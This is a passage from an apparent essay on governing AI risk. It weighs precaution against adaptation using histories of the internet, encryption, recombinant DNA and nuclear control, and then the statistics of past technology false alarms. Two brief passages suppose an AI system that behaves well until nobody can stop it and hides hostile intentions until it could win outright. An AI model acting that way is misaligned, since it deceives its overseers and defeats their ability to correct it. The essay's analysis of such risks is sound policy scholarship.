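| Prohibition | Banning a technology until its developers prove it safe | Nobody may train a system above a certain level of capability |
| Anticipatory regulation | Licences and other limits short of a ban | A company needs approval before it releases a powerful model |
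| Resilience | Education, labelling, openness and tools that help people prepare | Companies publish safety plans, and hospitals strengthen their defences against hackers |
| Adaptation | Living with the technology and learning from mistakes | Courts and customers deal with harms as they appear |

Thierer thinks resilience and adaptation suit most information technology, as they do hammers. Hammers occasionally kill someone, but people have adapted to them without licences or compulsory courses. He accepts that prohibition may be right for uranium, because the destruction it could cause is too great to bear.

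For information technology, Thierer wants evidence of clear harm or market failure before governments restrict it. If the harm is extinction, that evidence would come too late. Governments controlled uranium because physicists knew what it could do, before any private citizen had used it to destroy a city. Thierer's own exception therefore allows a forecast to justify a ban if the forecast is good enough, and people disagree about whether the forecasts for AI are good enough.

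Thierer takes much of this from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that taking risks usually makes life safer, because people learn from errors and become better at recovering from them. Wildavsky criticised "trial without error", his term for the demand that nobody try anything until they know how it will turn out. Someone who followed this rule could do nothing, and existing dangers would remain. Thierer applies the idea to playgrounds, citing research that found children hurt in a fall before the age of nine are less likely to fear heights as teenagers. Removing every climbing frame may therefore leave children more anxious.

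In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a related criticism of the precautionary principle, the rule that a plausible serious harm can justify restriction before anyone has proved it. He accepts weak versions, which say only that governments need not wait for certainty, but objects to the strong version, which makes developers prove that an activity is safe. He argues that the strong version forbids every option, including doing nothing, because each one creates some risk.

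Nuclear power is one of Sunstein's examples. A country that rejects reactors as too dangerous may burn more coal. Parson cites an estimate that pollution from coal-fired power stations killed about 13,200 Americans in 2010.

Sunstein thinks the strong precautionary principle seems helpful only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind losses more than they value equal gains, and tend to assume that nature is benign. They worry about dangers that come easily to mind, forget to ask how likely a disaster is, and miss the side effects of regulation. These habits could make people overestimate the danger of AI, but they could also make people underestimate it, because no example of human extinction comes to mind.

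Sunstein also thinks it can make sense to spend money to guard against a small chance of disaster, as governments do against terrorism. His argument therefore allows for precautions against AI, as long as anyone who proposes them also counts the harm they would do, such as delaying medicines or giving a more reckless developer the lead.

Dickinson (2026) makes the current case for waiting in *Law Proofing the Future*. He argues that the general law on fraud, injury and contracts can already handle new technologies, and that hasty special laws protect big companies from competition. After Mississippi required social networks to check users' ages, for example, the small network Bluesky stopped operating there. This is a real drawback of special laws, but general law mostly compensates people after they have been harmed, so it is much less useful against a harm that leaves nobody able to sue.

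### Errors that nobody survives

People learn from trial and error only if they survive their mistakes, so the method can't work for risks of extinction. Its proponents acknowledge that it has limits. Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, and Thierer quotes the columnist Tim Harford, who says that people can adapt only if they are confident they can withstand failure.

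This is a good argument against treating AI exactly like a hammer, but it doesn't show that experience is useless. Aviation has become extremely safe partly because airlines and regulators track failures that kill nobody. AI developers could learn from small failures in the same way if a catastrophe would be a larger version of them. But if a system behaved well until nobody could stop it, developers might draw the wrong lesson from the small failures.

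Speed matters as well. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares AI with a pandemic, in which a lockdown works much better before the disease has spread. If infections double every three days, a government that waits two weeks for better evidence will face

$$2^{14/3} \approx 25$$

times as many cases. The evidence for acting would have grown stronger while the action became less useful. Nobody knows whether harm from AI would spread like this. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that organisations adopt technology slowly suggests that most of it would not.

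### The internet and an early law that lasted

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, the policy analyst Michael Vermeer (2024) looked for guidance in the history of the internet, encryption, genetic engineering and nuclear technology. He calls the early internet perhaps the best example of a partnership led by private companies. The American government paid for much of the early research, then deliberately handed control to businesses and to engineers who agreed technical standards in public.

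President Clinton's administration made this approach official in July 1997 in *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. It said the private sector should lead, and any laws should be simple, predictable and as few as possible. The administration asked companies to regulate themselves on privacy and promised to reconsider if they failed. In May 2000, the Federal Trade Commission found that only about a fifth of a random sample of busy commercial websites at least partly followed all four of its basic privacy practices. It asked Congress for a privacy law but did not get one.

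Congress legislated early for the internet, although people who want governments to leave AI alone often cite this period. A New York court ruled in 1995 that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's post because it removed some offensive messages. CompuServe, which did not screen what it carried, had won a similar case in 1991. A company that moderated its users' posts therefore ran a greater legal risk than one that did not. Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden wrote Section 230 to fix this. It became law in 1996 with the Communications Decency Act's indecency rules and remained in force after those rules were struck down.

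Under Section 230, a website is not the publisher of what its users post, and sites that remove posts are also protected. Courts soon read the law broadly. In 1995 somebody posted Kenneth Zeran's telephone number on AOL with fake advertisements for T-shirts that mocked the Oklahoma City bombing. Zeran received death threats and complained to AOL, but the advertisements kept reappearing. In 1997 an appeals court ruled that he could not sue the company, even though it had known about the advertisements.

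Defenders of Section 230 say that without it, websites would delete anything controversial or stop accepting posts, and small sites could not afford the lawsuits. Critics such as the law professor Danielle Citron reply that it protects sites that encourage abuse, and they would protect only sites that take reasonable steps against it. Europe took a middle course in 2000 by making a site's protection depend on removing illegal material once its operator knew about it. European sites still carry users' posts, so the internet can survive with less protection than American companies have. But most of the largest internet companies are American. Defenders credit light regulation for this, although American companies also had more investors and a larger single market.

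Congress has found Section 230 very hard to change. Its main amendment, in 2018, removed some protection from sites that promote prostitution or sex trafficking. The amendment also created a new offence, which prosecutors had used only once by March 2021, according to GAO. In December 2025, senators from both parties proposed a repeal of Section 230 that would take effect after two years. Meanwhile, lawyers have looked for ways around the law, for instance by suing over a platform's design, as in the Los Angeles case about addiction.

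Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, became as hard to change as the technologies Collingridge worried about. It may not help AI companies much, since Cox and Wyden say it does not protect a company from liability for what its own AI writes.

### Encryption and the police

The same Clinton administration took nearly the opposite approach to encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Encryption was mostly a government matter until the 1970s, when academic researchers invented methods that anyone could use. The NSA feared it would no longer be able to read foreign messages. It tried to frighten researchers with export law, and when that failed, it began talking to them openly in 1979. Vermeer writes that they agreed on a limited security review, which worked while both sides thought it fair.

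The agreement broke down as banks and online shops began to need encryption too. In April 1993 the administration proposed the Clipper chip, a device for scrambling telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, which the government would split in two and store with separate agencies. Police with legal authority to listen to a call could obtain both halves.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to defeat the system. The chip worked only if a call included a valid block of data identifying the key, but it checked the block with a code just 16 bits long. A user could keep trying false blocks until one passed, which would take on average about

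$$2^{16} = 65{,}536$$

attempts and less than an hour. Criminals had little reason to buy the chip anyway, and foreign customers did not want a telephone that American officials could tap. It failed within a few years.

Export controls lasted longer. For much of the 1990s, companies could freely export only software with weak keys, usually 40 bits long. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the 128-bit keys available to Americans offered

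$$2^{128-40} = 2^{88} \approx 3 \times 10^{26}$$

times as many. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student in California, used about 250 computers to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. The National Research Council had concluded the year before that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. The government removed most of the controls in 2000.

Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI, told senators in 1997 that encryption the police could not unlock would "devastate" their ability to fight crime and prevent terrorism. For a long time nothing like that happened. American courts began publishing the relevant figures in 2001, and they reported no wiretaps in which encryption had kept investigators from the content until 2012, when there were four. By 2018 there were well over a hundred, out of about 2,900 wiretaps that judges authorised. These figures leave out cases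 in which police did not request a wiretap because they expected encryption to defeat it.

The FBI said it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 locked phones in a single year, then admitted in 2018 that it had counted many of them more than once. The true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. Police can also now use location records, online backups and tools for breaking into phones, which hardly existed in 1997. Freeh's warning came true late and in a weaker form, since police can no longer read many private messages but can still investigate crime.

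The encryption controls weakened security even after they ended. In 2015, 15 years after the government stopped requiring companies to use weak encryption in products for export, researchers found that attackers could trick many secure websites into using it. Critics had also warned that any access built for the police would attract other intruders. In 2024, American officials disclosed that Chinese state hackers had entered telephone companies' networks, including systems for court-ordered wiretaps. The officials then advised people at high risk to use encrypted messages.

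### The scientists who paused

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus that can cause tumours into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to pause certain experiments until scientists understood the risk better.

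About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work under restrictions. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these restrictions into detailed guidelines in 1976 and could enforce them by withholding grants.

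The NIH then relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated. In 1979, for example, researchers reported that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. By the early 1980s most experiments needed only basic precautions, and in 1982 the American government approved human insulin made by bacteria.

The feared cancer epidemic seems to have been a false alarm. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter but later regretted it. Even so, the pause was a modest precaution, since it delayed some experiments by only months. Parson adds that scientists knew so little in 1975 that the decision to resume may also have been a lucky gamble.

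Vermeer explains the agreement at Asilomar partly by its narrow agenda. A fairly small group of researchers discussed safety and avoided harder ethical questions. Four decades later, when scientists called for a halt to editing the genes of human embryos, they disagreed about ethics, more people had an interest in the outcome, and more money was at stake. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited despite his country's rules, and he later went to prison. Other researchers had known of his plans but did not stop him.

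Even at the time of Asilomar, the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret programme to develop biological weapons, partly with the new techniques, although Soviet scientists joined the agreement at the meeting. Vermeer repeats Berg's statement that academic and industrial laboratories everywhere observed the 1974 pause. The pause worked among scientists trying to avoid an accident, but it gave no protection against a government's weapons programme.

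### Why nuclear control relied on materials

The United States first tried to control nuclear weapons by keeping knowledge secret. A 1946 law restricted information about atomic energy and gave the government ownership of the key materials. But Soviet spies had already obtained much of the design, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. They produced a credible design in less than three years.

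They did not have to make the explosive material, which is much harder. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which a country can make only with reactors or large industrial plants. Inspectors can count and weigh these materials. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235, as roughly enough for a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 relies on such inspections. Under it, nearly all countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and let the agency check their materials.

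Controls on materials also failed at times. President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme spread nuclear technology for civilian use, which probably helped some countries towards a bomb. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever had them, and South Africa gave its weapons up. Intervention seems to have prevented some of the feared spread, since South Korea and Taiwan abandoned weapons programmes under American pressure. But countries also had reasons of their own not to build a bomb, including the cost.

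### Matching the histories to AI

Vermeer does not choose one of the four histories as the right model for AI. He says the choice depends on what AI turns out to be like:

- If AI is very dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor, governments could borrow from nuclear control, perhaps with an international agency that also shares the benefits.
- If AI poses little danger, governments could fund research and leave most decisions to companies and engineers, as with the internet.
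- If AI is dangerous but cheap to develop, shared rules among researchers, like those for genetic engineering, might help. Governments should be wary of repeating the encryption controls, which harmed American companies without keeping the technology from determined users.

This is a sensible way to use the past, but it leaves the hardest question open, since people disagree about which kind of AI they are dealing with. The answer may also change. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halves about every eight months. After four years, or six halvings, it would take

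$$\frac{1}{2^6} = \frac{1}{64}$$

as much. A system that only a few companies could afford at first might soon be within reach of many others, and nuclear-style controls on it would gradually stop working.

Scholars who compare AI with nuclear weapons mostly know that the comparison is imperfect. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from it. Critics object that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies develop it, that software is hard to detect, and that experts disagree about the danger. Several proposals treat advanced computer chips like plutonium. Only a few companies can make these chips, which helps regulators, but those companies sell millions of them. Most customers use the chips for harmless work, and a chip training a dangerous model looks much like one training a translation program.

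Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology is useful even where the two differ, because the comparison offers ideas about strategy and examples of approaches that failed. One of these was the Baruch Plan of 1946, a US proposal for an international body to control dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, and some scholars in the review think this was because the plan would have preserved America's lead. China might see a treaty that froze American companies' lead in AI as equally unfair.

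Hatz is right that a poor match can still teach something. But if both similarities and differences count as lessons, the comparison can suggest policies and objections without showing which policy would work. The review describes scholars who think the atomic bomb made people willing to discuss radical plans for a few years after 1945. People might not become that willing to discuss radical plans for AI until after a disaster.

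### What made early action work

The outcomes of the four histories depended on more than how early governments acted.

| Technology | Did experts agree on the danger? | Was there something physical to control? | Who did most of the work? | Result of early action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1970s | They agreed that it needed study | Yes, laboratories and bacteria | Scientists who relied on grants | A short pause, then rules that officials could relax |
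| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes, scarce materials | Governments | Secrecy failed; inspections slowed the spread |
| Encryption, 1990s | No | Very little | Companies and programmers in many countries | Weak security and little control |
| The internet, 1990s | Few expected serious harm | Yes, cables and servers | Companies and universities | Fast growth and a law that is hard to change |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | No | Yes, advanced chips, at least for now | Mostly private companies | Not yet known |

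Frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, has some of the features that helped. Only a few companies can afford to train these systems, and training takes huge numbers of specialised chips in data centres that are hard to hide, so governments could inspect large developers fairly easily. But once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anybody can copy them. Controlling the copies would be about as hard as controlling encryption software.

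Frontier AI also lacks the conditions that made Asilomar work. Its developers don't depend on government grants, and a pause could cost them billions of dollars. Biologists could test whether their bacteria were dangerous, but AI researchers can't be sure that a model will behave the same way outside a test. Vermeer points out that many of the people who wrote or signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause ignored it themselves.

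Officials also need to choose carefully what to regulate. According to *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), the scholar Matthijs Maas doubts that governments can usefully ban particular AI techniques, because the same technique has both harmful and harmless uses. He thinks they should focus on what systems can do.

How easily people can correct a rule may matter as much as when they make it. The NIH could relax its guidelines within a few years because it didn't need Congress to change them. Section 230 and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act were early laws too, but people have spent decades arguing over how to fix them. This suggests applying Collingridge's advice about machines to laws as well, and choosing laws whose mistakes are easy to undo. But a rule that is easy to relax is also easier for companies to weaken.

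Some American states have begun by requiring AI developers to disclose information. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will also require independent audits from 2028. These laws fall between anticipatory regulation and resilience on Thierer's scale, because they impose duties in advance but don't make companies get permission to release a model. They could help officials learn about harms before the technology becomes too entrenched to change, but only if somebody acts on the reports. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that differing state rules would hold the industry back.

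## How much can past false alarms tell us about a new warning?

Past alarms about new technologies are evidence about the alarm over AI, but they would not prove that AI is safe even if all of them had been false. Lawmakers who propose rules for AI often hear that people have feared every new technology and that the fears came to nothing. Simple arithmetic gives an idea of how strong the evidence from past alarms is.

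### From coffee to the end of civilisation

The weakest version of the argument relies on a single example. In *The doomers were right* (2025), the blogger algon33 recalls that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, compared fears of AI doom to old fears about coffee. In December 1675, Charles II of England ordered the country's coffee houses to close because he thought people used them to spread slander about the government, but he backed down within two weeks. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, is among the writers who have criticised the comparison.

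The coffee example could be meant in three ways. It could show that people have sometimes feared harmless things, which nobody disputes. It could be meant to show that people usually fear too much, but to establish that, somebody would have to count both the times people feared too much and the times they feared too little, as they did with tobacco and the painkiller OxyContin. Or it could be one small piece of evidence to add to others. That is a fair way to argue only if the speaker didn't go looking for the example, because anyone who searches for a foolish fear will find one, whether such fears are common or rare.

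People who worry about AI sometimes make the same mistake in reverse. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and soon afterwards Leo Szilard worked out how a chain reaction could provide it. Experts can therefore be wrong about what is impossible, but this example doesn't show that superhuman AI is possible or that it would be lethal.

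The essay in Palladium makes a much better argument because it compares the AI warning only with other popular predictions that technology would destroy civilisation. It finds no such predictions before the First World War, but says they have appeared regularly since.

| Popular fear | What has happened so far |
|---|---|
| War with ever more powerful weapons, after 1918 | The Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's people, but civilisation survived |
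| Fallout that would make the whole Earth radioactive, 1950s | No nuclear war; weather would probably have spread the fallout too unevenly |
| Nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks the sun, 1980s | No nuclear war; scientists still disagree about the cooling |
| Overpopulation and mass starvation, from 1968 | Food became more plentiful |
| Exhausted resources and pollution, from 1972 | Metals and fuels became more plentiful, and rich countries cut pollution |
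| Global warming that would make the planet uninhabitable, from the late 1980s | Warming continues, but few scientists expect it to go that far |

The essayist thinks these fears all became popular in much the same way. Researchers describe what would happen in an extreme case, such as a war that covered the Earth in radioactive cobalt. Some of them then argue, on weaker assumptions, that the disaster could come within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the story without the caveats. After twenty or thirty years people lose interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument. The essayist thinks people who warn about AI make the same unjustified leap, from arguing that a disaster is possible to arguing that it could come soon.

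The essay concludes that a warning's popularity shows very little about whether it is right, because the public has such an appetite for these stories. Readers should instead judge each prediction on its technical merits and insist on an argument with no missing steps. This is good advice, and even someone who expects AI to kill everyone could accept it.

The record is also less reassuring than a list of failed prophecies makes it seem. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. The Second World War did not do that, and the essayist points out that the Thirty Years' War of the seventeenth century killed about as large a share of Europeans. But tens of millions of people died in the Second World War, so Baldwin's warning was not a false alarm in the way the fear of coffee was.

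Nobody has fully tested the two nuclear fears, because they were about what would follow a nuclear war and there has been no such war. The essayist says the models behind nuclear winter have predicted badly, because smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells in 1991 did not rise as expected, and smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 cleared from the upper atmosphere faster than the models implied. Some scientists still take the danger seriously. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that more than 5 billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia.

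### What a run of false alarms is worth

In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a way to estimate the chance of something that has not happened yet. Suppose that every alarm has the same unknown chance $p$ of being right, and that before looking at the record one considers every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. After $n$ alarms and no catastrophe, low values of $p$ explain the record better than high ones. Averaging over all the values, weighted by how well each explains the record, gives the chance that the next alarm is right:

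$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\,(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{1}{n+2}.$$

There is no agreed count of past alarms, so these numbers are only illustrations. Twenty alarms without a catastrophe would give 1/22, or about 4.5%, and a hundred would give 1/102, or about 1%. The six fears in the table would give 1/8, or 12.5%, which is higher than the 10% that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave as his minimum for the next decade.

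So even a long run of false alarms doesn't bring the estimate close to zero, and a 1% chance of human extinction would still be a very serious risk. But the rule isn't a reliable estimate of the danger from AI, because it starts from a 50% chance of disaster before any cases are counted, which is far too high for most technologies. A common alternative starting point, proposed by the statistician Harold Jeffreys, roughly halves the results, to 2.4% after twenty false alarms and 0.5% after a hundred.

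The rule also treats all alarms as equally likely to be right, whether they are about jazz or hydrogen bombs. Laplace knew about this weakness. In his own example, he took recorded history as 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and calculated odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. He immediately added that the odds were far better for anyone who understood why it rises. Knowing how something works can matter more than any count of past cases, and for AI that knowledge could make the danger look either larger or smaller.

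A second calculation uses Bayes' rule to show how much an alarm should change someone's mind. Suppose, again for illustration, that 20 of 1,000 technologies, or 2%, are dangerous, and that people raise the alarm about all 20. The answer depends on how often they also raise it about the 980 safe ones.

| | Alarm about 90% of safe technologies | Alarm about 10% of safe technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous technologies with an alarm | 20 | 20 |
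| Safe technologies with an alarm | 882 | 98 |
| Chance that a technology with an alarm is dangerous | 20/902 ≈ 2.2% | 20/118 ≈ 17% |

If people panic about nearly everything, an alarm is almost no evidence that a technology is dangerous. Someone who put the chance of danger at 2% before the alarm should raise it only to 2.2%, but the alarm is no reason to lower it.

In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the villagers learn from his false alarms that he is an unreliable lookout. Their mistake is to act as if the false alarms also showed that there were no wolves.

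An alarm would be a sign of safety, however, if people feared safe technologies more readily than dangerous ones. Suppose they raised the alarm about 90% of safe technologies but only half of dangerous ones. The chance that a technology with an alarm was dangerous would then be 10/892, or about 1.1%, which is lower than before. People have missed real dangers, as when nobody warned for more than forty years that the chemicals in refrigerators might damage the ozone layer. But to use this exception against the AI warning, a sceptic would have to show that people do fear safe technologies more readily, and a list of false alarms can't show that.

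The result also depends on what counts as an alarm. If any worry counts, 90% may be about right. Victorian doctors thought the shaking of trains might drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers feared overhead electric wires, with some reason after a lineman named John Feeks died among them in 1889. But neither fear was about extinction. Warnings of extinction are much rarer, and those from the people who build the technology are rarer still. If only such warnings count, the second column of the table is probably closer to the truth, although nobody has measured the rate.

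Some critics accuse AI researchers in particular of crying wolf, because successive models have come out and the world has not ended. Their best-known example is GPT-2, a language model whose full version OpenAI held back in February 2019 and released that November. The example is weak because the company was worried about fake news and spam, not extinction. Critics also cite calls for strict rules on models that turned out to be harmless. In 2023, one policy group proposed strict requirements for models no larger than some that were already public. This was probably a mistake, but a group can propose a precaution without predicting a disaster if it isn't adopted.

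Some of the people warning about AI have been plainly wrong before, as Eliezer Yudkowsky was about nanotechnology. Such mistakes are a good reason to trust the forecaster less, but they are weak evidence that AI is safe. Other forecasts can't be judged yet. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton thought AI might overtake human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, so his forecast can't be called a failure before 2043.

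### Which past cases resemble AI?

Both calculations need a reference class, the set of past cases to compare with the new one. AI belongs to several, and they support different conclusions.

| Reference class | What happened | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New technologies of every kind | None has wiped out humanity | Most could not possibly have done so |
| Popular predictions that technology would end civilisation | None has come true so far | There are few cases, and some are untested |
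| Technologies whose own makers warned of disaster | Nuclear weapons proved as destructive as physicists feared; recombinant DNA did not prove dangerous | There are very few cases |
| The arrival of a more intelligent species | Humans helped to wipe out many large animals | AI is not a species, and people design it |

Sceptics tend to choose comparisons from the top of the table, and people who fear AI from the bottom. Evidence for the last comparison comes from Anthony Barnosky and colleagues, who reported in 2004 that at least 97 of the more than 150 genera of large land animals alive 50,000 years ago had disappeared by 10,000 years ago. But changes in climate probably contributed, and early humans wanted meat and land. People disagree about whether an AI system would want anything comparable.

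Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, say that using the past to dismiss the risk "stands on shaky ground". They argue that AI is advancing too fast and unpredictably for people to count on adapting as they have before. But if AI is that different from everything before it, what happened to the mammoths is no guide to its risks either. The survey also classifies sceptical arguments by the type of mistaken thinking involved, which presupposes that they are mistaken.

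A good reference class for a new warning consists of past cases that share the mechanism of the feared harm. In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, from starting because they thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been striking the Earth and other bodies with even greater energy for billions of years without destroying them. They relied on these similar collisions, not on past false alarms about other technologies, such as trains. Nothing equivalent to advanced AI has existed in nature for billions of years, so no comparison that close is available for AI.

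### How the record gets distorted

Even if everyone agreed on the reference class, the record of past alarms would be hard to interpret because people selectively remember and repeat fears that now look ridiculous. The Pessimists Archive collects old newspaper articles about the dangers of bicycles, radio and much else to remind readers of past hysteria. An article that correctly warned about asbestos would not fit that purpose. The collection proves that silly fears existed, but readers can't use it to estimate what share of all fears were silly.

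Many lists of false alarms also include harms that were averted, a result of the preparedness paradox. For example, several American authors cited acid rain as an exaggerated scare. People did stop talking about it, but American power stations have cut their emissions of sulphur dioxide, its main cause, by more than 90% since 1990, largely because of a law Congress passed that year.

A subtler distortion affects only warnings of extinction. If one of them had come true, nobody would be alive to write it down. Suppose there were 100 worlds, each of which developed 20 technologies with a 10% chance of killing everyone. The number of worlds left at the end would be about

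$$100 \times 0.9^{20} \approx 12.$$

Historians in each of the twelve would find that all twenty alarms had been false. Using Laplace's rule, they would estimate the next technology's risk at about 4.5%, less than half the true figure.

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom applied this reasoning to natural and accidental disasters in 2005. They argued that the Earth's long survival can't by itself show that such disasters are rare, because observers exist only on planets that have escaped them. They relied instead on when the Earth formed. If something often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that had formed early in the history of the universe and had not yet been destroyed. The Earth formed fairly late, and from this they calculated that disasters outside human control probably sterilise a planet like ours less than once in a billion years. No similar method works for newly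 invented technologies.

Philosophers disagree about how much this bias matters. John Leslie, whose estimate of the extinction risk Bill Joy quoted in 2000, imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen. The prisoner could not have observed any other result, but would still be right to suspect that the marksmen had missed on purpose. Similarly, humanity's survival may be some evidence that its technologies were not very dangerous. The bias also does not hide smaller catastrophes. If technologies often came close to killing everyone, some would probably have killed a tenth or a half of humanity, and survivors would have recorded it. No technology has done so, which somewhat supports the sceptics. But this is weaker evidence about AI if, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, a hostile system would hide its intentions until it could win outright.

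algon33 thinks the record is distorted in yet another way, because people judge old warnings by modern values. Critics of coffee houses said they would breed revolution, and on 12 July 1789 the journalist Camille Desmoulins called Parisians to arms outside a café, two days before the fall of the Bastille. Machines did put textile workers out of work. Books did make people worse at reciting long poems from memory. Most people now think these changes were worth it, but those who gave the warnings might not agree.

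This is a useful correction, and it fits the handloom weavers well. But algon33 judges the warnings very generously, while conceding that they were often vague and got many details wrong, and that people did not foresee the benefits. algon33 also says, without offering evidence, that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works, whereas Gentzkow and Shapiro found that early television did not noticeably harm American children's test scores. Even the panic over Dungeons & Dragons counts as correct for algon33 because players now treat devils as heroes, although the parents of the 1980s were afraid of real demons. By a standard this loose, almost any warning would count as correct. The argument also has little bearing on extinction, which would be a disaster by nearly anyone's values.

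A dataset of technology alarms would deal with some of these problems, but nobody seems to have compiled one. The compilers would need to choose cases by a fixed rule before looking at the outcomes, for example by taking every alarm in certain newspapers and scientific journals over a century. For each case they would record what people feared, who gave the warning, whether the technology's builders agreed, what anyone did about it and what happened. They would also need a list of harmful technologies that nobody warned about. Without that list, they could calculate how often alarms are false but not how often technologies cause harm without any warning. Even this dataset would not remove survivor bias, and it would probably contain very few warnings that resemble the one about AI.

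### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The nearest thing to such a dataset concerns health and the environment. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 study for the European Environment Agency, collected 88 cases that earlier writers had described as overreactions. Most came from a few books that criticised regulation, so they should have included the critics' best examples. Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if it passed two tests:

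1. A government had acted on the suspected risk, for instance with a ban or a warning label. Further study of the risk did not count.
2. Later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which they put at 67–95%, that the risk did not exist.

Only four of the 88 cases passed. The full list divides as follows.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
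| Real risk | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Avoiding one risk would have created another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | The sweetener saccharin |

The result depends heavily on the two tests. The first makes sense in a study of regulation, but it excludes the MMR scare, one of the most harmful false alarms of recent decades, because governments kept recommending the vaccine while frightened parents refused it. Counting all 11 unregulated alarms as false would raise the total from 4 to 15, or 17% of the list. At least one of them was justified, though, because the Dalkon Shield contraceptive injured many women.

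The second test stops critics from counting any unsettled case as a false alarm, yet in some of those cases the evidence has since shifted in their favour. A 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer. Hansen and Tickner also classed the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, though most food regulators would dispute that it is one at normal doses. They admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

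Even with these corrections, the study weakens arguments that rely on lists of past scares. By Hansen and Tickner's count, about a third of the cases on the critics' own lists were real dangers, including passive smoking, PCBs and global warming. But the study doesn't support its broader claim that false alarms are few compared with missed dangers. The 88 cases were not a random sample of all alarms, and Hansen and Tickner did not count missed dangers in the same way. They were also writing for a series on early warnings that governments had ignored. Hardly any of the 88 cases involved information technology, and none was a warning of human extinction.

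One of the four genuine false alarms shows how reasonable such an alarm can look beforehand. In January 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. The strain resembled the virus that had killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919. Health officials also had three past patterns to guide them. Major epidemics seemed to come every eleven years, in 1946, 1957 and 1968. Dangerous strains seemed to return after sixty or seventy years. And no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic.

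President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. Officials suspended the programme that December, after reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. By then about 40 million people had been vaccinated, and the nerve disease was several times more common among them than among the unvaccinated. The epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the committee never properly discussed the idea.

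Sceptics can fairly cite this case, because a false alarm led to deaths as well as financial costs. But it also shows the risk of relying on a small reference class. The officials had studied the historical record carefully, yet they drew a confident conclusion from a handful of cases. People who conclude that AI is safe because a handful of predictions of doom failed are taking a similar risk.

### Why forecasters could not agree

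Careful argument might settle the matter even if historical patterns can't. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the institute brought together 11 people sceptical of the danger from AI and 11 worried about it. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well.

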